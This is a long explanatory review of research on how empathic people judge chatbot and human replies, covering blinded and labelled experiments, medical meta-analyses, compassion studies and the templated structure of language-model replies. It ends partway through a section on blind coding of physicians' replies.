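# Measuring perceived empathy in AI responses when the source is hidden or revealed

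## Perceived empathy, and what hiding or revealing the author changes

Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader judges a reply to be, whatever its author felt. Psychologists and computer scientists measure it, mostly with rating scales, to compare support from people with support from chatbots. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to generate text from vast amounts of human writing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026) cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

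Readers who don't know who wrote a reply usually rate the chatbot's above the human's, but the same reply usually scores lower when readers believe an AI wrote it. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) call these "two dueling effects" in *AI-Generated Empathy*. Both can hold at once.

### One reply, several questions

*Do people want empathy from AI?*, a post by a team that studies the subject, gives the example of a researcher whose paper is rejected by a journal without being sent out for review. The researcher is embarrassed in front of colleagues and doubts that friends outside the field would understand, so they turn to ChatGPT. The reply treats the disappointment as reasonable and adds, "you're doing great by continuing to push forward, even when it's tough." How empathic is this reply?

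That question could be about the words, which offer validation and encouragement rather than tips on the next journal. It could be about whether the author understood what the rejection was like, felt anything about it, or wanted to help. Or it could be about whether the researcher felt understood. Questionnaires often mix these. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had participants agree or disagree with "The response was empathetic", which is about the text, and with "Reading this response makes me feel cared for", which is about the reader. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, worded their empathy items around what "the author seems" to detect, experience or want.

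Psychotherapy researchers faced the same problem long before chatbots. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) split an empathic exchange into phases in which the listener resonates inwardly with what the speaker feels, the listener tries to convey that understanding, and the speaker takes it in. Any of these phases can fail. For example, a therapist may feel a great deal but say nothing, or say it and be misheard. *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) noted that outside judges' ratings of therapists' empathy usually correlated only weakly with clients' own reports, and sometimes not at all. Barrett-Lennard did not consider poor instruments a plausible explanation, because the measures were reliable.

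A chatbot's reply fits this scheme awkwardly. Barrett-Lennard counted skilled mirroring of a person's words as expressed empathy only if an inner response lay behind it. But a client's questionnaire measures only whether the client felt understood, and that score can be high with or without an inner response.

### What the word covers, and what a rating leaves open

Researchers commonly divide empathy into three components. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, and some papers, including Festor and colleagues', call it emotional empathy. Motivational empathy is caring enough to want to help, which other writers call compassion or empathic concern. A reader might rate the reply to the rejected researcher high for recognising disappointment, low for sharing it, and somewhere in between for wanting the researcher to carry on.

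Not everyone uses "empathy" for all three. *Empathy at the Gates* points out that some prominent critics of empathy mean only the affective part. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science. Davis and co-authors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Lay people disagree too, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). So when raters score a reply's empathy on a single item, they may be judging different things. Some instruments are longer, such as the ten-item Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale described in *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024), but that scale also records users' perceptions.

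A high rating therefore does not show that an AI has any of the three components. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) holds that AI does not and cannot have empathy, and studies what people perceive. Even if that claim is wrong, whether AI has empathy is a separate question from whether people perceive it, because the dispute over machine emotion depends on evidence from inside the models. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's preferences by adjusting those representations. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) replies that these representations do not narrow attention or shift motivation as emotions do in living things.

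Readers' ratings cannot settle which of those positions is right, because changing the label on a reply can change its rating without changing the system that wrote it. People can also fail to recognize real empathy. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that a parent's empathy does not lose its value when the child fails to see it as genuine.

People also disagree about whether the gap between perceived and real empathy matters. Some critics regard empathic wording from a machine as deceptive. Wenger and colleagues accept that such expressions are "fake", in the sense that the machine produces them without any feeling or motive, but they also describe a recipient-focused view, in which the question is whether the person feels comforted and cared for. On that view, perceived empathy is worth measuring in its own right, though a comforted reader may still be no better off a week later.

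### Separating who wrote a reply from who is said to have written it

The source of a reply is who or what wrote it, and the label is what participants are told about who wrote it. In ordinary use the two usually agree, since a person who opens ChatGPT knows that a machine will answer. An experiment with truthful labelling keeps them in agreement. Researchers can also make them differ, for instance by presenting a chatbot's words as a person's. A crossed design varies source and label independently, which produces four combinations. The average ratings in this table are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7. In each pair of letters, the first stands for the source and the second for the label.

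| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Source: AI** | AH = 5.6 | AA = 5.0 |
| **Source: human** | HH = 4.8 | HA = 4.4 |

The source effect, S, is the difference between AI-written and human-written replies under the same label, averaged here over the two labels:

S = ½ [(AH − HH) + (AA − HA)] = ½ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7

The label effect, L, is the difference between replies labelled human and replies labelled AI with the source held constant, averaged over the two sources:

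L = ½ [(AH − AA) + (HH − HA)] = ½ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5

A positive S means that readers prefer the AI's text, and a positive L means that the AI label costs a reply points. Now take the comparison that people meet in daily life, AI text labelled AI against human text labelled human. That is AA − HH, or 0.2. Subtract L from S and the two mislabelled cells, AH and HA, cancel out:

AA − HH = S − L = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

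This holds for any four numbers. The claim that AI is rated higher concerns S, and the claim that the AI label lowers ratings concerns L, so both can be positive. Which replies are rated higher under truthful labels depends on which effect is larger. If the AI label lowered ratings more, with AA at 4.6 and HA at 4.0, S would still be 0.7 but L would rise to 0.9, and the human replies would be rated 0.2 higher. The balance differs between studies. For cognitive empathy, the first experiment by Festor and colleagues gives S − L = 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.40 on a five-point scale. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found the two sources about equal under accurate labels.

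The averages can hide an interaction, which is the amount by which the source effect changes with the label:

I = (AA − HA) − (AH − HH) = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

Here the AI label lowers ratings of AI text more than ratings of human text, so the AI text leads by less under the AI label. This interaction drops out of the identity above, but it matters when an experiment fills only part of the table. A team that shows only AI-written replies under both labels learns AH − AA and nothing about human text. Subtracting AH − AA from AH − HH gives exactly AA − HH, which is 0.2. If the team instead subtracts the label's effect on human text, HH − HA, it gets 0.4, which is wrong by the size of the interaction. Borrowing a source effect from one paper and a label effect from another is riskier still, because scales, texts and raters all differ.

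The table does not cover blinded ratings, in which researchers do not tell raters the source. Raters may still guess it. A rater who assumes that a person wrote every reply is in effect reading under a human label, and one who recognizes a chatbot's style is not blind. The gap between AI and human replies in blinded ratings is therefore close to a source effect, but it need not equal S.

Participants may skim past a source label or disbelieve it, so careful experimenters add a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed or remembered the label. A prominent label can also create demand characteristics, which are cues that let participants guess what the researchers expect and so shape their answers. For example, a person who sees "written by AI" on every page may work out that the study is about attitudes to AI and answer accordingly.

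### The size of a difference

Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers often report a standardised mean difference, written *d* or *g*. It is the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Say chatbot replies average 5.2 and human replies 4.6, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.2. The gap of 0.6 is half a standard deviation, so *d* = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average chatbot reply then scores above roughly 69% of the human ones. (The *g* version adds a small correction for small samples.)

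Because *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation, it can change even when the average reader's preference does not. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the same gap of 0.6 points would give *d* = 0.75. For the same reason, the identity S − L = AA − HH holds for standardised differences only if all of them share one standard deviation.

### Recipients and observers

A recipient is the person whose own problem the reply answers. An observer is a third party who only reads the exchange. Observers are cheap to recruit and can rate many replies to the same problem, but they cannot report what it was like to receive one. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues pointed out early, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), that even if third parties rate AI replies as warm, we still need to find out whether recipients feel understood and cared for. Feeling heard is the usual name for a recipient's sense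 of having been understood, validated and cared for.

In three of their four studies, Wenger and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves in a written scenario, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and then rate a reply addressed to them. This is closer to receiving support than judging a stranger's exchange is, but the situation is still imaginary. The fourth study used participants' own experiences.

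Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, measured how much empathy readers feel *towards* an AI storyteller, which is different from how much empathy they perceive in an AI's responses. Festor and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as a conflicting result on perceived empathy.

### From ELIZA to language models

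Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966 (*Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, IEEE Spectrum). *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a simple program that searched each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it using a fixed template, and reassembled the pieces into a reply. For example, a template could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days". The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly act as if ignorant of the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. Weizenbaum thought that users made this assumption themselves, and that it helped them keep their sense of being heard and understood.

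The paper also contains the idea of a label experiment, in which the source stays the same and only what subjects are told about it changes. Weizenbaum proposed leading some subjects to believe that a person in another room was typing ELIZA's replies, and asked what subjects would come to believe if told that they faced a machine. He added that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

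Half a century later, Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, built an agent for the peer-support service Koko that searched users' past replies for one that suited a new problem. They collected ratings from 37,169 users. People still rated fresh replies from peers significantly higher than the agent's, and found only 79% of the agent's acceptable, according to *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*. The study did not isolate the effect of the source, because Koko presented the agent's reply as a stopgap until peers answered, and people had originally written the agent's words.

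With language models, the gap reversed. In 2023 Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare physicians' and a chatbot's answers to medical questions from a Reddit forum, without knowing which was which. The professionals judged the chatbot's answers more empathic, according to Wenger and colleagues. Yin and colleagues then separated the actual source from the presumed one and had recipients rate the replies. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues did something close to what Weizenbaum had proposed, on a large scale. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, some labelled human and some labelled AI. By 2026 the review by Ong and colleagues could draw on 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column. The most common design had observers rate human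 and AI replies to short descriptions of someone in need of support.

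## Blinded ratings of chatbot and human replies

The evidence that chatbots write more empathic replies than people comes mainly from experiments in which observers rate both without knowing who wrote which. The best known is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), which used chatbot replies collected less than a month after ChatGPT's release.

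### Physicians on a public forum

Ayers and colleagues took their questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer anyone's medical questions. Moderators check the credentials of volunteers who say they are health professionals. The team drew 195 questions at random from those that a verified physician had answered in October 2022, and pasted each into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They deleted phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and showed the question and the two replies, in random order, to three raters from a team of licensed health professionals. Each rater chose the better reply and then scored both for quality of information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided", on a scale from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic).

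The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The chatbot's replies had an average empathy score of 3.65, compared with 2.15 for the physicians'. When the three raters' scores for each reply were averaged, 45.1% of the chatbot's replies (88) scored 4 ("empathetic") or higher, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' (9), a ratio of 9.8. This ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 3 ("moderately empathetic"), the percentages are 85.1 and 19.5, and the ratio is 4.4.

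The raters were comparing full-length chatbot answers with short replies from physicians who had volunteered to answer strangers in public, with no medical record to consult and no continuing relationship with the patient. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, and a quarter of them had 17 words or fewer. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote, "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT opened with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, said when to see a doctor and ended by saying that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, scoring it 4.67 for empathy and the physician's 2.33. But the physician did answer the question, and may not have been trying to do more.

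Length accounts for some of the gap, since the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words, but raters still preferred the chatbot in 62.0% of evaluations involving the longest quarter of physicians' replies. The empathy item may also have measured other qualities. Among the physicians' replies, empathy and quality scores correlated at 0.59, so raters tended to find the more informative replies more empathetic. Ayers and colleagues had not validated either scale, and the raters were coauthors of the paper. The team hid the source of each reply, but some raters may have recognised the chatbot's style, and the team did not report asking them to guess the source. The basic result does not depend on those particular raters, because *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the same pattern among a large sample of online participants.

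*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), a similar blinded comparison, shows how much the choice of human writers matters. The chatbot was again ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, but the human answers came from the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School, where physicians and pharmacists draft each answer and a senior physician approves it. All three evaluators rated the physicians' information higher. The least experienced evaluator gave it a median of 5 out of 5, against 2 for the chatbot. The study did not measure empathy, and its 70 questions came from health professionals with difficult cases, so the result does not contradict the forum study on its main point. But the chatbot, which had beaten the forum physicians on quality of information, did much worse than physicians who were answering as part of their job.

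### Fifteen medical comparisons

By November 2024 there were enough studies of this kind for a meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies into one estimate. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, screened 987 records and kept 15 studies. They included only studies that used material from real patients, such as emails, portal messages or forum posts, rather than invented scenarios. In 13 of the 15, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals.

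Thirteen studies, including one that favoured humans, had data that could be pooled. All of them tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. Howcroft and colleagues translate this into about two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that a reader comparing one ChatGPT reply with one practitioner reply will find ChatGPT's more empathic.

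The average conceals a very wide spread, as the pooled studies show when they are set out by who wrote the human replies.

| Human writers | Model | Standardised difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| Volunteer physicians on r/AskDocs | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
| Specialists on a German question platform | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
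| Physicians interpreting laboratory results | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
| Surgeons, on thyroid conditions | GPT-4 | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
| Mental health professionals on social media | GPT-4 | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Plastic surgery staff, on breast reconstruction | GPT-4 | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
| Physicians, on autism | GPT-4 | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Hospital reception nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
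| Clinic staff answering their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Rheumatologists, on lupus | GPT-4 | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Neurologists, on multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

Howcroft and colleagues report an I² of 97%, meaning that chance explains only about 3% of the variation between results. The average of 0.87 therefore covers situations that really differ, and is a poor guide to any one of them. The nine GPT-4 studies average 1.03, but given their published spread, the true difference in a new study of the same kind could be anywhere from about 0 to 2.1. The four GPT-3.5 studies average 0.51, with an interval that includes zero. The two models' averages do not differ significantly, so there is not enough evidence here to conclude that GPT-4 writes more empathically than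 GPT-3.5.

Staff replied to their own patients, with access to records and earlier care, in only two of the 15 studies. The differences in those studies were 0.48 and −0.99, both well below the pooled figure. Only one study, the comparison with neurologists, used a validated empathy questionnaire, the ten-item Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale. Its difference of 0.15, or 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, is the smallest in the chatbot's favour. The other 14 studies used unvalidated measures, mostly a single question. The chatbot's largest leads come from studies with neither an established relationship nor a validated questionnaire, but three studies are not enough to prove that either one shrinks the gap, especially as they also differ in specialty and model.

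The two exceptions to the general pattern both come from dermatology. One study compared ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 with dermatologists replying to their own patients. Physician raters found the dermatologists significantly more empathic, and other raters also tended to, but not significantly. Researchers in the other study counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in live chat transcripts instead of collecting empathy ratings. Clinicians made more of these statements in total, although Med-PaLM 2, a model built for medical questions, made more statements of compassion. Med-PaLM 2 had not been prompted to use empathic language, and the report does not mention blinding. Nothing in either study suggests that skin conditions explain the results. The use of patients' own doctors in the first study and the counting method in the second are at least as plausible as explanations.

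Howcroft and colleagues judged six of the 15 studies to be at serious risk of bias and the other nine at moderate risk. Some of the six drew on Reddit, where people may post because they cannot get timely care elsewhere. In others, a human expert checked the AI's output and blocked unsafe replies, so it is hard to tell how the chatbot would have done alone. Many papers also lacked the means and standard deviations needed for pooling, so the team approximated some of them.

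The forum physicians' brevity cannot explain the whole gap. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* used 100 questions from the German platform, which connects patients with a panel of specialists, and the gap was still 1.44. In that study, however, ChatGPT had explicit instructions to write as if it were a physician.

### Why the pooled estimates differ

Psychologists Ong and colleagues ran *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* to support their 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*. Their estimate is smaller. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports it as *g* = 0.54 from 19 effect sizes, all favouring AI. The meta-analysis also covered the effect of labels, which, according to the review, favours replies labelled as human.

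The difference between 0.54 and 0.87 could be due to chance, since 0.54 is right at the lower end of the interval around 0.87. But the human writers also had different tasks. In most of the studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed, they answered a short description of a person in need and knew they were supposed to be supportive. A clinician with a full inbox may be trying only to answer the question. The chatbots in the medical studies used sympathetic wording even though, as Howcroft and colleagues note, they generally had no instructions to stress empathy. If this explanation is right, the larger gap in the medical studies reflects how much sympathy clinicians express unprompted more than how much they can express.

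A comparison by Gueorguieva and colleagues fits this account. They hired freelance writers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The freelancers wrote 234 words on average, more than four times as many as the forum physicians. Readers still rated the replies from three language models higher, but by only 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations.

Part of the difference may come from how the effect is standardised. The forum study's gap of 1.5 points becomes a standardised difference of 1.91 because it is divided by a small standard deviation, about 0.79 judging by the published confidence intervals. That standard deviation is for scores averaged over three raters, which vary less than single ratings because averaging cancels some of the differences between raters. The same 1.5 points would give a smaller standardised difference if it were calculated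 from single ratings. Studies handle this differently, so the standardised differences combined in a pooled estimate are less comparable than they appear.

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and obtained a third, still higher estimate of 1.02, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.60. Their review adds little independent support because it covers some of the same work, including the forum study. They also describe that study's 9.8 as an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of percentages. The odds ratio for 88 replies against 9 is about 17.

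### Writers asked to be compassionate

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht made the clearest attempt to give human responders a fair chance in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a set of four preregistered experiments with 556 participants in total. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy events and five of painful ones. Participants read one human reply and one GPT-4 reply to each account. They rated, from 1 to 5, how far each reply reflected the writer's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was (reverse-scored). Then they chose the reply that better addressed the account.

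In the first two experiments, the team asked ten online participants to write compassionately to the person who wrote each account. Seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the ten writers, and the team kept the five who most often ranked near the top. The team also asked GPT-4 for an appropriate empathetic response, generated five replies to each account, and used all of them.

In Experiment 1, 54 participants who didn't know the source of any reply rated GPT-4's replies at 4.08 and the selected writers' at 3.50. The published effect size, *d* = 0.73, divides this gap by the standard deviation of the participants' differences between the two scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, the usual method for comparing groups, gives about 1.04. Only the second figure is comparable with the pooled effect size of 0.87, so the gap in this experiment is larger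 than average, although 0.73 makes it look smaller.

In Experiment 2, 197 new participants rated replies from the same writers, and about half were told truthfully who had written each reply. GPT-4 led by 0.65 points among participants who did not know the source and by 0.27 among those who did. Participants chose GPT-4's reply 68% of the time when the source was hidden and 57% when it was revealed.

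In **Experiment 3**, five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, all trained to answer crisis calls, wrote replies to the same ten accounts. Among 247 participants, GPT-4's replies led by 0.83 points when participants were not told who wrote them and by 0.38 points when they were. Participants chose GPT-4's replies 74% of the time in the blinded group and 62% of the time in the informed group.

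In **Experiment 4**, the 58 participants were told who had written each reply. They read six of the accounts, with replies from GPT-4 and the crisis responders, and still rated GPT-4 as more compassionate (3.91 against 3.41). They also rated the replies for understanding, validation and care. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, with the largest gap on care (3.24 against 2.69). These ratings accounted for only part of its lead in compassion.

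Labeling replies with their true source removed more than half of GPT-4's lead in experiments 2 and 3 but did not reverse it. Because each reply had either no label or the true one, the experiments cannot separate how much the AI label lowered GPT-4's scores from how much the human label raised the writers' scores.

Surprisingly, in a supplementary comparison, readers rated the crisis responders' replies as no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs, and preferred neither group. The task may have put the responders at a disadvantage, because they usually help people by telephone and here had to write a single message to a person who did not exist. This explains the result better than the inclusion of happy events, which crisis lines seldom hear about, since GPT-4's lead over the responders was larger for painful events (0.71 points) than for happy ones (0.51). There were also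 only five responders, all volunteers from one organisation. Recruiting more readers makes the estimate for those five more precise, but it cannot show how other responders would have done.

Even so, human indifference is unlikely to explain the chatbot's advantage in these experiments, because the people had instructions to be compassionate and the amateurs had been selected for compassion. The blinded gaps of 0.58 to 0.83 points are about half the 1.5-point gap in the forum study, which also used a five-point scale but different questions. Giving the human writers a supportive task seems to narrow the gap but not close it.

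Mental health specialists writing within their own field have not clearly done better. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians compared psychological advice in Swedish from a chatbot and from experts, without knowing which was which. They rated the chatbot's advice as equal to or better than the experts' in quality. It also came across as strong in affective and motivational empathy, which a machine might seem least able to convey.

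### Newer models

Most of this evidence concerns models from 2022 to 2024. The newest models in published comparisons with human replies appear to be GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, also used r/AskDocs, taking 50 recent questions, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician. Four medical practitioners rated the human and AI replies in ten domains, including empathy.

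Both models received significantly fewer negative empathy ratings than the forum replies. Raters agreed that Gemini's replies were empathetic in more than 90% of ratings, while GPT-5 did not reach 90%. Raters commonly complained that replies failed to acknowledge the user's emotions.

The chatbots' lead over forum physicians thus seems to hold with different models. It is still unclear how much of that lead depends on using forum replies as the comparison, and Cornelisse and colleagues say they did not intend those replies as a benchmark of physicians. The raters did not know which AI model had produced a reply, but the paper does not report whether the team also hid which replies were human and which were AI. The team kept each AI reply's formatting and links, which could have identified it as AI.

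### Comparing texts and comparing carers

A blinded comparison can establish that readers prefer one text to another as a reply to a given message, which is the information needed for some purposes. Ayers and colleagues suggested that chatbots might draft messages for clinicians to edit, and Howcroft and colleagues proposed that clinicians write the content and AI adjust the tone. Both proposals change the text, so readers' preferences between texts are relevant evidence.

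These ratings are not enough to conclude that the chatbot is a more empathic carer than the doctor or crisis worker. Every comparison that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed was based on written words, even in the one study where patients spoke aloud. In person, a doctor may show attention by nodding or leaning forward. A responder on the telephone can hear that a caller has started to cry, wait, and ask what happened. A single written reply gives neither of them a chance to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

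In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the chatbot's success to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many people's guesses tends to beat most of the individual guesses. A language model learns from the supportive writing of countless people, and Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that combining it "wears off the sharp edges" of individual replies. On this view, each experiment compares one person's reply with a blend of many people's, and the blend can be rated higher even if nobody in the crowd is a poor carer. The analogy is loose, because a comforting message has no single correct wording that would correspond to the true value when a crowd guesses an animal's weight. Still, it could explain how a model beats most individual writers without having any empathic ability that they lack.

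Howcroft and colleagues go further than their data when they write that text-based AI is "unlikely to cause harm through deficits in empathy". The raters in all 15 of their studies were observers (clinicians, students, lay people, or patients standing in for the person who had asked), and none of them had to decide what to do after reading the reply.

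## What in the wording of chatbot replies raises empathy ratings

Readers who don't know who wrote a reply can judge it only by its wording, so the chatbots' lead in blinded ratings must come from the text. To find the source of that lead, Gueorguieva and colleagues split replies into phrases and classified what each phrase does. They developed ten "tactics" from research on empathy and social support and from the replies themselves, then grouped the tactics under the three components of empathy.

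| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | States their own reaction, such as sorrow | Affective |
| Validation | V | Treats the person's feelings as reasonable or normal | Affective |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength or ability | Affective |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings | Cognitive |
| Information | I | Gives facts or resources | Cognitive |
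| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation | Cognitive |
| Self-disclosure | – | Shares a similar experience of their own | Cognitive |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | Motivational |
| Assistance | – | Offers to help personally | Motivational |
| Questioning | – | Asks about the person's feelings or situation | Motivational |

The first set contained 290 replies by the 27 hired freelancers and 101 by each of the three models, all to the same 101 Reddit posts. In a blinded test, 500 online participants each rated four to eight replies for empathy on a five-point scale. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the models' averages ranged from 4.14 (Llama 3.1) to 4.20 (Qwen 2.5).

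Three coders marked which words in each sentence served which tactic, and counted consecutive uses of the same tactic as one. On 100 replies that all three coded, their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed less about the order of tactics. Turning one coder's sequence into another's took 3.68 changes on average, in sequences about 10.6 tactics long. One of the three then coded the remaining replies.

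### The template, letter by letter

This coding turns each reply into a string of letters, and most of the models' strings fit one pattern:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

Square brackets hold a set of letters, any of which will do. A plus sign means one or more letters from the set, and a question mark means one or none. The match has to begin at the start of the reply. Suppose someone writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time and can't face telling their family. This invented reply fits the whole pattern:

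| Step | Words in the reply | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| X? | I'm so sorry to hear that. | X |
| [PV]+ | You've failed three times now and dread telling your family, which would discourage anyone. | P, V |
| [XE]? | You've shown real determination. | E |
| [AIP]+ | You could ask for a mock test, since nerves cause many failures. | A, I |
| [VXER]+ | One bad morning doesn't make you a bad driver. | R |
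| [AIP]+ | It might help to tell one relative first. | A |
| [VXER]+ | You'll get there. | E |
| [AIP]+ | Try to book the next test while the practice is fresh. | A |

A reply also matches if it stops after the fourth step or any later one, as long as no text is left over. A reply that completes all eight steps matches even if it then continues in some other way. If the writer had opened with "I failed four times myself", the reply would not have matched, because the pattern doesn't include self-disclosure.

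Gueorguieva and colleagues developed the pattern on the first set of replies, then tested it on a second set, which used newer models and 1,000 different Reddit posts. The human replies in the second set were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words.

| Writer | Average words | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 234 | 40.3% | 81.7% |
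| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 166 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit users | 183 | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 179 | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 168 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 120 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The second set is the fairer test because the pattern came from the first. Its tags are noisier, though, because a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) assigned them. On replies that people had already coded, the model's tags agreed well with the human codes for advice but poorly for reappraisal. Most of the newer models' replies still matched the pattern.

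The low human figures show that people don't write like the models, but people may still have habits of their own. The pattern does not include three of the ten tactics, and people use one of those three a great deal. Other evidence does indicate that human replies vary more. The frequencies of the ten tactics correlated at only 0.37 between the hired writers and the Reddit users, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 between older and newer models of the same family. The hired writers' 40.3% may also be too high, because the team could not rule out that a few of them had used AI.

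The tactics in the template can't explain the models' higher ratings on their own, because the hired writers used nearly all the same ones. The writers paraphrased in 91.0% of their replies, gave advice in 88.6%, and used about as many different tactics per reply as the models did (5.5, against 5.1 to 5.5). But the models switched between tactics more often. Dividing the average number of tactics by the average word count gives about 5.2 per 100 words for the hired writers and 6.6 to 7.1 for the models. A model's reply therefore returns to the reader's feelings, or to the details of their post, after a shorter stretch of advice. That is a plausible reason for the higher ratings, but Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their study as descriptive and did not design it to find the most effective template. The instructions also differed, with the people told to write as a close friend and the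 models as a peer supporter.

Festor and colleagues found that readers rated AI-written relationship advice higher for cognitive and motivational empathy. These ratings would fit a style built on paraphrase and advice, although nobody coded the texts for tactics.

### What the models leave out

None of the three models in the first set disclosed a personal experience. The hired writers did so in 17.2% of their replies, and the Reddit users, who had chosen to answer strangers, did so in 68.2%. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to avoid such disclosures, since a chatbot's claim to have been through a divorce, for example, would be false. GPT-4 Turbo also never offered personal help, and it asked a question in only 5.9% of its replies.

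In the first set, self-disclosure can explain very little of why people's replies scored lower than the models'. For self-disclosing replies alone to account for the gap, each would have had to score about 2.7 points below the other human replies, on a scale that spans only four points. Self-disclosure might matter more among Reddit users, but the team collected ratings only for the first set. It might also affect recipients differently, since they could be glad to hear from someone who has been through the same thing.

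### Blind coding of the medical replies

The forum physicians' replies differ from the chatbot's in other ways. For *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, eleven undergraduate assistants coded the replies to 65 of the questions from the r/AskDocs study. They did not know who wrote each reply, and nobody mentioned AI during their training. Five or six of them scored each reply on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present).

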